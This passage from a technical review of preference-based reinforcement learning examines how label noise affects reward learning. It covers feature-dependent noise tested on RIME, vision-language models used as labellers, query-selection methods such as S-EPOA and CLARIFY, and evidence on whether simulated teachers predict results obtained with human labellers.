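The best evidence for the diagnosis behind PrefMoE comes from varying the number of labellers. With labels from ten people, PrefMoE and PrefMMT performed about equally. As the pool grew to 100, PrefMMT's score dropped sharply while PrefMoE's hardly changed. Independent random mistakes don't become more common when more people share the work, so the growing gap suggests real differences between people. Yuan, Wang and colleagues say that every condition used the same number of pairs, but they don't explain how ten people supplied as many labels as 100.

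However, the way the labels were collected should remove much of the disagreement that PrefMoE is designed to handle. Yuan, Hao and colleagues gave every annotator the same written criterion for each task. For the walker, a robot about to fall loses to one walking normally, even if the first has travelled further. They also provided five worked examples and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on pairs that experts had checked. On a driving task, these steps raised agreement with experts to 98%.

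Repeated labels would help distinguish the two diagnoses. If everyone shares a criterion and makes random mistakes 10% of the time, two people disagree on 18% of clear pairs, and one person who labels the same pairs twice changes their answer at the same rate. If half the people value speed and half value steadiness, each person mostly repeats the same answer, but two people chosen at random disagree half the time on pairs where the criteria conflict. If the labels also recorded who gave them, researchers could check whether knowing the labeller improves predictions of that person's other answers. Neither *Similarity as Reward Alignment* nor *PrefMoE* reports such measurements.

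Simulated teachers could provide a cleaner comparison. One dataset would mix labels from two teachers with different ground-truth rewards, and another would come from a single teacher, with enough labels flipped at random to produce the same rate of contradictions. If PrefMoE's experts capture differences in the teachers' criteria, its lead over PrefMMT should be larger on the first dataset.

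## Errors that depend on what the teacher is shown

Most of the robustness results so far come from teachers that flip every label with the same probability. Such a teacher picks the wrong clip as often when comparing a walk with a fall as when comparing two nearly identical walks. Li, Kethireddy and Das tested teachers whose mistakes depend on the two clips being compared, in the January 2026 study in which they also reran RIME with uniform noise.

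### A flip probability for each pair

Let N(σ⁰, σ¹) be the probability that the teacher flips the correct label for a pair of segments. Uniform noise is the special case in which N is the same number for every pair. With feature-dependent noise, N varies from pair to pair, and the overall error rate is its average:

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\left[N(\sigma^0, \sigma^1)\right]$$

Two teachers with the same error rate can therefore make very different errors. A teacher with 10% uniform noise has a one in ten chance of mislabeling any pair. Another might always mislabel the most similar tenth of pairs and label the rest correctly. Asking about the same pair repeatedly corrects the first teacher's mistakes but not the second's. The argument that random flips average out requires an error rate below one half on every pair, so it also fails for the second teacher.

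Earlier teachers fit the definition, although Li and colleagues believe they are the first to introduce this idea to preference-based reinforcement learning. B-Pref's Stoc teacher makes most of its errors on close pairs, and its Myopic teacher errs on clips with misleading endings. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) tested RIME and other methods with a teacher that guesses when the episodes behind two segments have nearly equal returns. The 2026 study is new in the range of error types it covers and in comparing each with uniform noise at the same error rate.

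### Which labels the teachers get wrong

The error rate sets how many labels are wrong, and a rule determines which ones:

| Type of noise | Pairs the teacher tends to get wrong | Possible human cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | The recorded states and actions are nearly the same | The clips look alike |
| Encoded distance | The clips are close after a network has compressed them | The clips show the same kind of movement |
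| Torque | The clips differ greatly in torque, the turning force at the joints | Violent movement distracts from the goal |
| Margin | The reward model predicts nearly equal rewards | The pair is hard for person and model alike |
| Mixtures | The margin is small and one of the other conditions holds | Several difficulties coincide |

Raw distance is the straight-line distance between two clips, each represented as a long list of numbers (1,150 for a 50-step Cheetah clip). It can miss similarities that a person would notice. For example, two robots with the same gait but half a stride out of step have very different joint positions at each moment. For encoded distance, Li and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on clips from an earlier run. This network compresses its input and then reconstructs it, reducing a Cheetah clip to 128 numbers in the compressed form.

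Margin noise, also called uncertainty-aware noise, is the least natural model of a person, because the errors depend on the learner's reward model, whose predictions a human labeller cannot see. The rule makes sense only if the same pairs are difficult for people and reward models. Margin noise also gives each algorithm a different set of wrong labels, since each trains its own reward model.

The mixtures combine margin noise with raw distance, encoded distance or torque, with weights set by a number α between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues also tested an adversarial teacher designed to defeat RIME's filter. This teacher lowered returns on every Meta-world task but did less harm than uniform noise on Walker-walk.

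### The order of the clips

The definition assumes that N is symmetric, meaning that N(σ⁰, σ¹) = N(σ¹, σ⁰), so a teacher makes the same mistake whichever clip comes first. Distance is always symmetric, but a difference in torque is symmetric only as an absolute value, because swapping the clips flips its sign.

Suppose one clip has a torque of 30 and the other 10. The absolute difference is 20 in either order, but the signed difference is 20 when the more vigorous clip comes first and −20 when it comes second. A negative number can't be a probability, so a program would have to treat it as zero or use it only to rank the pairs. Either way, the teacher would make its torque errors only when the more vigorous clip came first.

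If errors depend on the absolute difference between clips, a teacher that mislabels every high-contrast pair consistently teaches the reverse of the correct preference. If they depend on the signed difference and the clips are in random order, about half the labels on these pairs would be wrong. The right and wrong labels would largely cancel out, leaving the learner with little information about these pairs. The reward model could not learn the pattern in the errors, because it scores each clip without information about which came first.

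Real labelling systems can also break the symmetry assumption. For example, the small vision-language model in Müller and Kudenko's experiments favoured the second image.

### RIME's results with each type of noise

The main experiments use RIME on Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk with error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Each result is an average over five runs. Walker and Cheetah have 1,000 labels per run and Quadruped has 4,000, whatever the error rate. These are the returns at 10% and 30%:

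| Type of noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Raw distance | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Encoded distance | 884 | 663 | 601 | 369 | 402 | 230 |
| Torque | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Margin | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Raw distance and margin | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |
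| Encoded distance and margin | 829 | 267 | 569 | 433 | 523 | 150 |
| Torque and margin | 728 | 338 | 522 | 403 | 478 | 130 |

Feature-dependent noise can reduce returns much more than uniform noise. On Cheetah-run with 30% noise, the return was 182 under margin noise and 473 under uniform noise. This gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 40% noise, the return was 2 under margin noise and 309 under uniform noise.

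Raw-distance noise can also do less harm than uniform noise. On Walker-walk at 40% noise, the return was 360 with raw-distance noise and 120 with uniform noise. This gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, but it is less convincing because the study makes 96 such comparisons, and a few gaps of that size would occur by chance.

Feature-dependent noise, including the adversarial teacher, gave a lower return than uniform noise in 30 of 32 comparisons on Cheetah-run and 24 of 32 on Quadruped-walk, but only 11 of 32 on Walker-walk. These comparisons are not independent. For each task and error rate, all eight types of feature-dependent noise share the same five uniform-noise runs as a baseline, so an unusually good or bad set of baseline runs can change eight results at once.

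This may have happened on Walker-walk, where RIME's returns with uniform noise at 20% and 30% were far below those that Cheng and colleagues reported. Its returns with each of the eight feature-dependent noise types at those two error rates were also below those figures. Walker may therefore look like an exception only because its uniform-noise baseline was so low.

The mixtures were usually the most harmful, with one of the three giving the lowest return in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and error rate. But Li and colleagues tried several values of α for the mixture of torque and margin and report an "optimum" for each combination, presumably the most harmful value. Choosing the lowest of several noisy averages exaggerates the harm. Some of the choices may also reflect luck, since the chosen α rose from 0.5 to 0.9 as the error rate increased on Walker-walk but fell from 0.9 to 0.1 on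 Cheetah-run. The two mixtures with distance used α = 0.5 throughout. Excluding the mixture of torque and margin, one of these two was still the most harmful type in 8 of the 12 combinations.

The results are more consistent in an appendix that covers Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer. Raw-distance noise, margin noise and their mixture gave a lower return than uniform noise in 33 of 36 comparisons. The counterpart of torque noise, based on how far the robot's hand moves, was much easier to handle. On Button Press with 40% noise, its return was 2,907, compared with 1,238 for uniform noise and 68 for margin noise.

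### Why similar clips can produce cheap or costly errors

An error on two nearly equal clips can do little harm to the learned reward. If their true returns are 40 and 39, a reward model that learns the wrong order has misjudged a difference of 2.5%, and a policy that imitates the worse clip loses almost nothing. Li and colleagues give this explanation for why the policy still learned fairly well on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run with 40% raw-distance noise.

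Errors on close pairs are harder for RIME's filter to catch, because the reward model gives the right and wrong labels almost the same probability. These errors are therefore more likely to be used to train the reward model, but each one may matter less.

Whether the total effect is good or bad depends on how closeness is measured. Raw distance is based on what the robots did. Margin noise is based on the rewards the model predicts, which can be nearly equal because the clips are similar or because the model hasn't learned the difference. An untrained reward model may give almost the same score to a motionless walker and one that walks at the target speed, although the true reward for walking is six times as large. A wrong label on this pair has a small enough loss to pass the filter, and it trains the model to prefer standing still.

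Margin noise thus corrupts the labels the model would learn most from. Disagreement sampling can make this worse, since it favours similar pairs. This fits the results on Cheetah-run at 40%, where the return was 270 with raw-distance noise and practically zero with the margin rule added.

Similar recordings can also have very different rewards. In one reward formula for Button Press, most of the reward comes only once the arm is almost at the button, and two clips may be close in raw distance even though only one reaches it. Mislabeling such a pair is a serious error, which may be why raw-distance noise did more harm on Meta-world than on Walker-walk. Li and colleagues similarly point out that clips close in encoded distance, which compares their compressed forms, need not have similar rewards.

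For torque noise, they argue that errors with a visible pattern are easier to detect, and that more errors make the pattern clearer. But RIME has no step that looks for patterns. It only compares each label with the reward model's prediction, and the model can learn patterned errors if they are common enough. Torque errors may be easier to detect simply because segments that differ greatly in torque also differ greatly in reward, so the model confidently predicts the opposite of a flipped label. The results do not show that torque errors are generally easier to detect at high error rates. On Cheetah-run with 40% errors, the return was 114 under torque noise and 309 under uniform noise.

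### RIME against methods without a filter

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, which have no mechanism for detecting wrong labels. They report that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on Cheetah-run, 63% on Walker-walk and 56% on Quadruped-walk. They conclude from this that a method without explicit denoising can outperform RIME in most settings.

The returns they list give lower figures. The table counts only the seven feature-dependent types they tested with all four methods, at four error rates each, and also gives the average return over those 28 settings:

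| Task | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF | Settings in which another method beat RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 535 | 452 | 479 | 267 | 13 of 28 |
| Cheetah-run | 394 | 440 | 457 | 241 | 24 of 28 |
| Quadruped-walk | 267 | 173 | 165 | 171 | 8 of 28 |

At least one of the three other methods beat RIME in 45 of the 84 settings (54%). If all four methods were equally good, that figure would be about 75%, because each would be the best in only a quarter of settings.

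RIME had a higher return than PEBBLE in 54 of the 84 settings, RUNE in 51 and SURF in 69. It had the best average on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. No single rival was better overall, although PEBBLE and RUNE were both better on Cheetah-run.

The filter seems to lose some of its value when errors depend on the pair. RIME's average return was 21% lower with feature-dependent noise than with uniform noise on Cheetah-run, and 19% lower on Quadruped-walk. PEBBLE's was 8% lower on Cheetah-run and slightly higher on Quadruped-walk. On Walker-walk, RIME's return rose and PEBBLE's fell, but RIME's low return with uniform noise makes that result hard to trust. The mixture of torque and margin also gave PEBBLE a lower return than uniform noise in 11 of 12 cases, so its effect can't come only from getting errors past the filter.

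On Hammer, RIME lost its advantage over RUNE when uniform noise was replaced with raw-distance noise. At 10% uniform noise, RIME's return was 4,058 and RUNE's was 2,180. At 10% raw-distance noise, RIME's return fell to 1,378, while RUNE's was 2,468. RIME trailed both RUNE and SURF on this task at all four levels of raw-distance noise. Across all three Meta-world tasks, however, it beat both in 33 of 48 settings with raw-distance noise, torque noise, margin noise, or a mixture of raw-distance and margin noise.

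RUNE performed better in this study than in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where it fell well behind PEBBLE on Cheetah-run. Here the two had similar returns. Li and colleagues describe RUNE as the most stable of the four methods. SURF was again the worst on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, and Li and colleagues suspect that the extra labels it generates are the cause.

### Vision-language models as teachers

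Vision-language models used as teachers make their own errors, so researchers don't have to invent a rule to generate them. Li and colleagues tested three models from the open Qwen2.5-VL family, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The tasks were CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and Soccer, a Meta-world task in which a robot arm moves a ball into a goal.

The models compared single images instead of 50-step segments. Li and colleagues first prompted the model to describe both images and how they differed with respect to the goal. In a second prompt, they asked which image was closer to the goal. The model could answer that it was unsure or detected no difference, and the program left those pairs out of training.

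Li and colleagues then trained with uniform noise at each model's error rate. Returns on CartPole are negative, and values closer to zero are better:

| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
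| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

On CartPole, the smallest model's labels were only slightly more accurate than coin flips. The controller still learned from them, but it failed completely when trained with uniform noise at the same error rate. Li and colleagues found that most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images, such as a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right at almost the same angle.

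If 45.8% of labels are wrong and errors are equally likely on every pair, the averaging formula for random flips makes 100 labels worth less than one correct label. A teacher that is always right about clear pairs and guesses on the others would have the same error rate if it guessed on 91.6% of pairs. About eight of its labels in every 100 would still be reliable, all of them on the pairs that matter most.

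Uniform noise gave the better return in four of the six comparisons, including those for both larger models on CartPole. With 7% of labels wrong, the 32-billion-parameter model's errors led to a return of −158, compared with −22 for uniform noise. The larger models had only one run each, so differences like this may be due to chance. Chance may also explain why, on Soccer, the 72-billion-parameter model made fewer errors than the 32-billion-parameter model but led to a lower return.

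Li and colleagues also observe that learning on CartPole was faster with the smallest model than with the larger ones, and suggest that noisier teachers can give more effective feedback. But the smallest model also led to the worst final return of the three, and the larger models were each run only once, so their learning speeds are uncertain too.

No policy solved Soccer with either kind of noise. Many of the errors again involved similar images, but some came from misreading the scene. In one case the model described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal. Such an error is harmful because it gives a low rank to the outcome the robot is supposed to achieve.

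Earlier measurements support the link between similarity and error. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), the source of the two-stage prompts, reports the accuracy of labels on seven tasks, with GPT-4V labelling cloth folding and Gemini-Pro labelling the rest. It sorts image pairs into ten groups by the difference in progress towards the goal. Accuracy generally rose with this difference, most clearly on CartPole, Soccer and opening a drawer. Policies trained on these labels matched or exceeded those trained on error-free labels on six of the seven tasks, including Soccer. Errors on similar images evidently did not prevent learning on those six tasks, although the labelling models and the method's settings differ from those in the Qwen experiments.

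Remedies for uniform noise may not transfer to such labels. Mean absolute error greatly improved PEBBLE's performance on Button Press when labels were flipped at random, but Müller and Kudenko found no improvement from it with labels from their small vision-language model. However, their learned scores only supplement a built-in reward, so better labels would help their method less.

### Choosing pairs the teacher can tell apart

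If errors are more common on pairs of similar clips, the learner can also avoid asking about those pairs, as Mu and colleagues' method S-EPOA does. In their tests with people, labels agreed with the true reward less often when the two clips had closer returns. They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, disagreement sampling favours pairs with similar true returns.

Mu and colleagues simulate a teacher that compares the returns of the two full episodes the segments come from. If the returns differ by less than a fraction ε of the recent average return, the teacher picks a winner at random. With an average return of 600 and ε = 0.3, it guesses whenever the difference is below 180. They call ε the error rate, but the share of wrong labels depends on which pairs the learner selects. With disagreement sampling at ε = 0.3, the teacher could tell only 33% of pairs apart on Cheetah-run.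 It guessed on the other 67%, so about 34% of its labels were wrong.

S-EPOA replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase with one in which the robot learns a set of distinct behaviours, called skills. A second network estimates the return of each skill under the learned reward. The program then scores each candidate pair by multiplying two terms:

$$I = (1 + \text{difference in estimated return}) \times (1 + \text{disagreement})$$

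The program rescales both the disagreement and the difference in estimated return to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with the greatest disagreement but no difference in estimated return scores 2, while a pair with 0.6 for each quantity scores 2.56. The program therefore favors questions that are both informative and easy enough to answer.

This raised the share of pairs the teacher could tell apart from 33% to 48% on Cheetah-run and from 24% to 46% on Walker-run, but only from 36% to 38% on Quadruped-walk. S-EPOA beat PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME in most of the locomotion tests. With a teacher that made no errors, it also learned faster than its baseline, so part of its advantage comes from better exploration or more useful questions. The comparison with RIME therefore doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding wrong labels.

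*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method for fixed datasets. It trains a network to place clips far apart if the teacher could choose between them and close together if the teacher found them too similar. It then uses existing labels to find the distances at which the teacher can usually decide, and favours new pairs at those distances. In tests on nine tasks, CLARIFY had the highest average on all nine at a skip rate of 0.5 and on eight at a rate of 0.7.

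The simulated teacher in those tests skips a question when the clips are too similar. Skipped questions waste part of the label budget but add no wrong labels to the reward model's training data. The results therefore show that clearer questions save labels, but not how well the method copes with a person who guesses when unsure.

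## Whether simulated teachers predict results with real people

Simulated teachers are based on the assumptions that people judge clips by the task's total ground-truth reward over each clip and that their mistakes follow a simple pattern, such as a fixed chance of picking the wrong clip. If people judge clips by something other than this reward, no error rate will make the simulated teacher resemble them.

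Researchers still rely heavily on these assumptions. For example, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used only error-free simulated labels in its main experiments. But several studies have trained controllers on both human and simulated labels, so we can check how closely the results agree.

### Human and simulated labels on the same tasks

In an early test in 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with labels from an error-free program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, they trained controllers with either 700 human labels or 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated ones. On most tasks, a human label was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. On seven Atari games, training with 5,500 human labels often gave results similar to training with 40% fewer simulated labels.

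If random flips explained the whole difference, the human error rate under the averaging formula would be about 15% on the worst of these robotics tasks, since (1 − 2 × 0.15)² ≈ 0.5, and about 11% in Atari. Both are not far above the 5–10% that Ibarz and colleagues later estimated for their own Atari labellers. But Christiano and colleagues suggest other causes too. Contractors labelling the same run sometimes disagreed with one another, and they worked at uneven rates, so many labels covered a narrow range of behaviour.

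On two tasks, human labels trained better controllers than the task's own reward did. Human labels clearly beat simulated ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot standing upright. In the racing game Enduro, random exploration rarely gets the controller past another car. The labellers favoured any progress towards passing one, and the controller learned more from their labels than the same kind of algorithm did from the game score. Randomly flipping an error-free simulated teacher's labels cannot reproduce these gains, because flips only remove information.

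The comparison between human and simulated teachers is rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five runs, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks. The researchers also removed the penalty for large torques from the robotics rewards, because people cannot see torque in a video. This brought the rewards closer to what a person could judge, so human and simulated teachers may differ more on other benchmarks. For example, the hopper and walker rewards in D4RL still include a penalty for effort.

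### Why people and simulated teachers disagree

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled pairs of three-second clips themselves and compared their answers with those of an error-free simulated teacher. The tasks involved a four-legged robot in a maze, the hopper and the walker, and a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. They describe the disagreement rates as quite high on every task.

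In one example, the maze robot is closer to the goal in one clip but has flipped over. The simulated teacher picks this clip, and the person picks the other. In a walker example, the simulated teacher ignores a fall. Labellers had written instructions to mark down a walker that was about to fall or was using only one leg, even if it had travelled further. The labellers, who were familiar with robotics, were applying a criterion that the reward formula leaves out. Counting their answers as errors would assume that the formula describes the task better than the instructions do.

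Some of the disagreement may be less serious because people could call a tie, while this simulated teacher always picks one clip. A tie therefore can't match the teacher's answer, even when the two clips are almost equally good.

Kim and colleagues warn that tests with simulated teachers "can generate misleading information" and call for a new benchmark.

### Whether the ranking of methods changes

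For choosing a method, the size of the scores matters less than their order. Kim and colleagues trained three reward models on each kind of label. One scores single steps, as in PEBBLE and RIME. The other two, a recurrent network and Preference Transformer, also take the earlier part of the clip into account. The table shows average scores over four datasets per group, with eight runs for each dataset:

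| Tasks | Labels | Step-by-step | Recurrent | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Mazes | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopper and walker | Simulated | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Hopper and walker | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Simulated | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

In the mazes and on the arm tasks, the methods rank in the same order with simulated labels as with human ones. On the hopper and walker, the recurrent network is best with simulated labels and Preference Transformer is best with human ones. This difference depends on the hopper's medium-expert dataset alone, where Preference Transformer scored 39 with simulated labels and 69 with human ones, with standard deviations of about 30. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer comes first and the recurrent network second with both kinds of label. Policy scores on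 this dataset are also a poor measure of reward quality, so the evidence that the ranking really changes is weak.

The fall in the step-by-step model's score is more worrying for research on noisy labels. On the hopper's medium-replay data, the model scored 63 with simulated labels and 12 with human ones, a gap of more than four standard errors. The simulated teacher adds up the rewards of single steps, exactly as this model assumes, but a person may judge a movement by what came before it. Simulated labels may therefore make the kind of reward model that PEBBLE and RIME use look better than it would with human labels.

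A second comparison comes from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which tested DPPO against Preference Transformer's rewards combined with either IQL or CQL, another offline algorithm. DPPO and the IQL version did about as well with simulated labels as with human ones, but the CQL version did much worse with simulated labels. An and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of label should not be treated as interchangeable, but their results do not clearly show a change in ranking. With human labels, the CQL version already had the lowest average on the locomotion tasks (62, against 68 for IQL and 79 for DPPO), and simulated labels mainly widened the gap.

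Here human labels gave a better result than simulated ones for the method most affected but a worse one for the step-by-step model, so no single correction would convert simulated scores into human ones.

More recent results suggest that the average difference can be small. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human labels over seven datasets. Four people from outside robotics labelled the Meta-World tasks, where the scores differed by less than two points. On the walker's medium-expert data, however, the score fell from 108 with simulated labels to 91 with the human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected. Their three reward models all scored between 108 and 111 on that dataset with either kind of label, so the effect of using human labels depends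 on the method as well as the task.

### Five students and a backflip

Unlike in these comparisons, Cheng and colleagues tested a method designed for noisy labels, RIME, with people who were likely to make mistakes. They recruited five students from unrelated subjects with no knowledge of robotics and told them only that the goal was to train the hopper to do backflips.

Training paused at intervals so that the students could compare new clips, for a total of 100 labels in sessions of ten. Each student taught RIME and PEBBLE at the same time. The program shuffled the pairs of clips from the two runs so that the student did not know which algorithm a pair came from. It returned each label to the run the pair came from and kept each student's labels separate. Labelling took each student about five minutes, or 20 with the waiting time.

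The students' labels disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward almost 40% of the time. RIME still learned to perform consecutive backflips and did significantly better than PEBBLE.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret as an error rate. If the students had flipped 40% of their labels at random, 100 labels would have been about as useful as four correct ones. RIME failed on Cheetah-run at this error rate even with 10,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues, using an older algorithm, needed 900 of their own labels to teach a backflip. The students' labels were therefore probably more informative than labels with 40% random errors. The students may have disagreed with the reward mostly on close pairs, as with feature-dependent noise, or had a different idea of a good backflip.

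The hand-written reward is also a doubtful standard, because it is unclear how to write one for some behaviours. Christiano and colleagues chose the backflip as an example.

A trial this small can show that success with untrained labellers is possible. Each student taught both algorithms without knowing which was which, so differences in the students' ability or care cannot easily explain RIME's lead. But the trial had only five pairs of runs, all on one task. If the algorithms were equally good, RIME would win all five by chance one time in 32.

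The trial also doesn't show which part of RIME helped. The warm start rewards novelty, and turning over in the air is unusual for a hopper, so RIME may have had an advantage before it received any labels. Cheng and colleagues argue that good results with several simulated teachers make good results with people more likely, but they also call for simulated noise closer to human noise.

### Labels that contradict the reward more than half the time

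The largest reported disagreement between human labels and ground-truth reward comes from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues found that existing human labels for the pen-turning task contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in the pen-human dataset and 55% in pen-cloned. They describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

Random mistakes alone are an unlikely explanation. Let m be the probability of a random mistake, and let c be the share of pairs on which the person's own criterion favours a different clip from the task reward. The expected rate of disagreement is then

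$$d = m + (1-2m)\,c$$

If the person judges by the task reward, c is zero and the disagreement rate is m, so a labeller who makes random mistakes less than half the time will disagree with the reward less than half the time on average. If m is below one half, the expected disagreement rate can exceed one half only if c does too. With m = 0.1, for example, a disagreement rate of 60% would require the two criteria to conflict on 62.5% of pairs, and the students' 40% would require them to conflict on 37.5%.

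Each pen dataset has only 100 labels, so the standard error is about five percentage points. Someone answering by coin toss would contradict the reward at least 60 times in 100 about 3% of the time, and at least 55 times about 18% of the time. Across both datasets, they would contradict it at least 115 times in 200 about 2% of the time. So the labels might be no better than coin tosses as a guide to the reward. But someone who followed the reward and made random mistakes 40% of the time would contradict it at least 60 times in 100 less than 0.01% of the time.

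The labellers were probably not guessing. *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, which used the same pen labels, describes them as domain experts with specific criteria. They may have valued something the reward formula ignores, or consistently misread the same feature of the videos. Either would raise c in the formula, so the percentages alone don't show which happened.

The rate could also have a more mundane explanation. It will be too high if the comparison counts ties as contradictions. Mixing up which clip a label refers to would turn 40% into 60%, and the two teams do use different codes. Kim and colleagues, who collected the labels, use 1 to mean that the second clip is better, while Yang and colleagues use 1 for the first. Checking a few pairs against their videos would show whether this happened.

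The performance of policies trained on these labels doesn't establish whether the labels are accurate. An and colleagues report scores of 76 and 75 for DPPO on the two datasets, while IQL with the true reward scored 54 and 51. DPPO's high scores suggest that the labels aren't mostly wrong, since a method that follows wrong labels should do badly. But IQL with rewards learned from the labels scored 53 and 43, close to its scores with the true reward given how much the runs varied, so the choice of reward may have little effect on this task.

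Imitation could explain that, because the Adroit data include human demonstrations and a policy that stays close to them may do well regardless of the labels. Yang and colleagues added a behaviour-cloning component to their method for this task, on which it scored 70 and 89. They interpret the labels as noise and support this with an experiment on Quadruped, where performance dropped as they flipped close to 50% of the simulated labels. This shows the effect of random flips, but not that the pen labels contain them. Training on the pen labels with every answer reversed would be more informative, because unchanged scores would mean the labels had contributed little.

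### What simulated teachers still offer

Cheng and colleagues' main comparison included 1,500 preference-based training runs, which needed about 19 million labels. At three to five seconds per label, people would have needed 16,000 to 27,000 hours to provide them. Human labels from one run would not have been enough for the others, because each controller produces its own clips.

Researchers can control a simulated teacher's error rate, and they also know exactly which of its labels are wrong. Huang and colleagues could therefore measure what share of the labels that TREND selected were correct. Human labels don't come with known correct answers, so researchers can't tell whether a filter has discarded a mistake or a legitimate preference.

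Simulated teachers work well for testing how a method works, such as whether its filter catches randomly flipped labels. Predicting how the method will perform with a particular group of people also requires evidence about those people.

### A better test

Using a fixed set of clips would make a test with people practical, because every method could train on the same labels. About 1,100 labels are enough to estimate a disagreement rate to within three percentage points. One person could provide them in 55 to 90 minutes, at three to five seconds per label. Having several people label the same pairs, and label some pairs twice, would help separate mistakes from differences in criteria.

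In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each answered 100 randomly chosen questions to teach a controller a goal in a maze. The best version of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. Training on everyone's labels combined worked better than training on most individuals' labels, but the combined set was six times as large, so the comparison doesn't show whether combining people's views helps in itself.

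To test whether simulated teachers predict human results, researchers could train each method on three sets of labels for the same pairs:

1. The human labels.
2. Ground-truth labels with random flips, at the same rate of disagreement with the reward as the human labels.
3. Labels from a simulated teacher whose settings fit the answers of a separate group of people.

If the methods rank differently on the first two sets, the disagreement rate alone is not enough to predict which method will work best. If the third set gives the same ranking as the first over enough tasks and runs, the fitted teacher would be a reasonable substitute for people in larger experiments. Training on random and reversed labels as well would show on which tasks the labels barely matter.

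The task's own reward should not be the only measure of success, since the labellers may have wanted something else. Kim and colleagues also watched pairs of clips of trained maze controllers themselves, without knowing which method had produced each clip, and preferred Preference Transformer's more often. A better test would ask the people who gave the labels to judge, also blind, whether the robot had learned what they meant to teach it.
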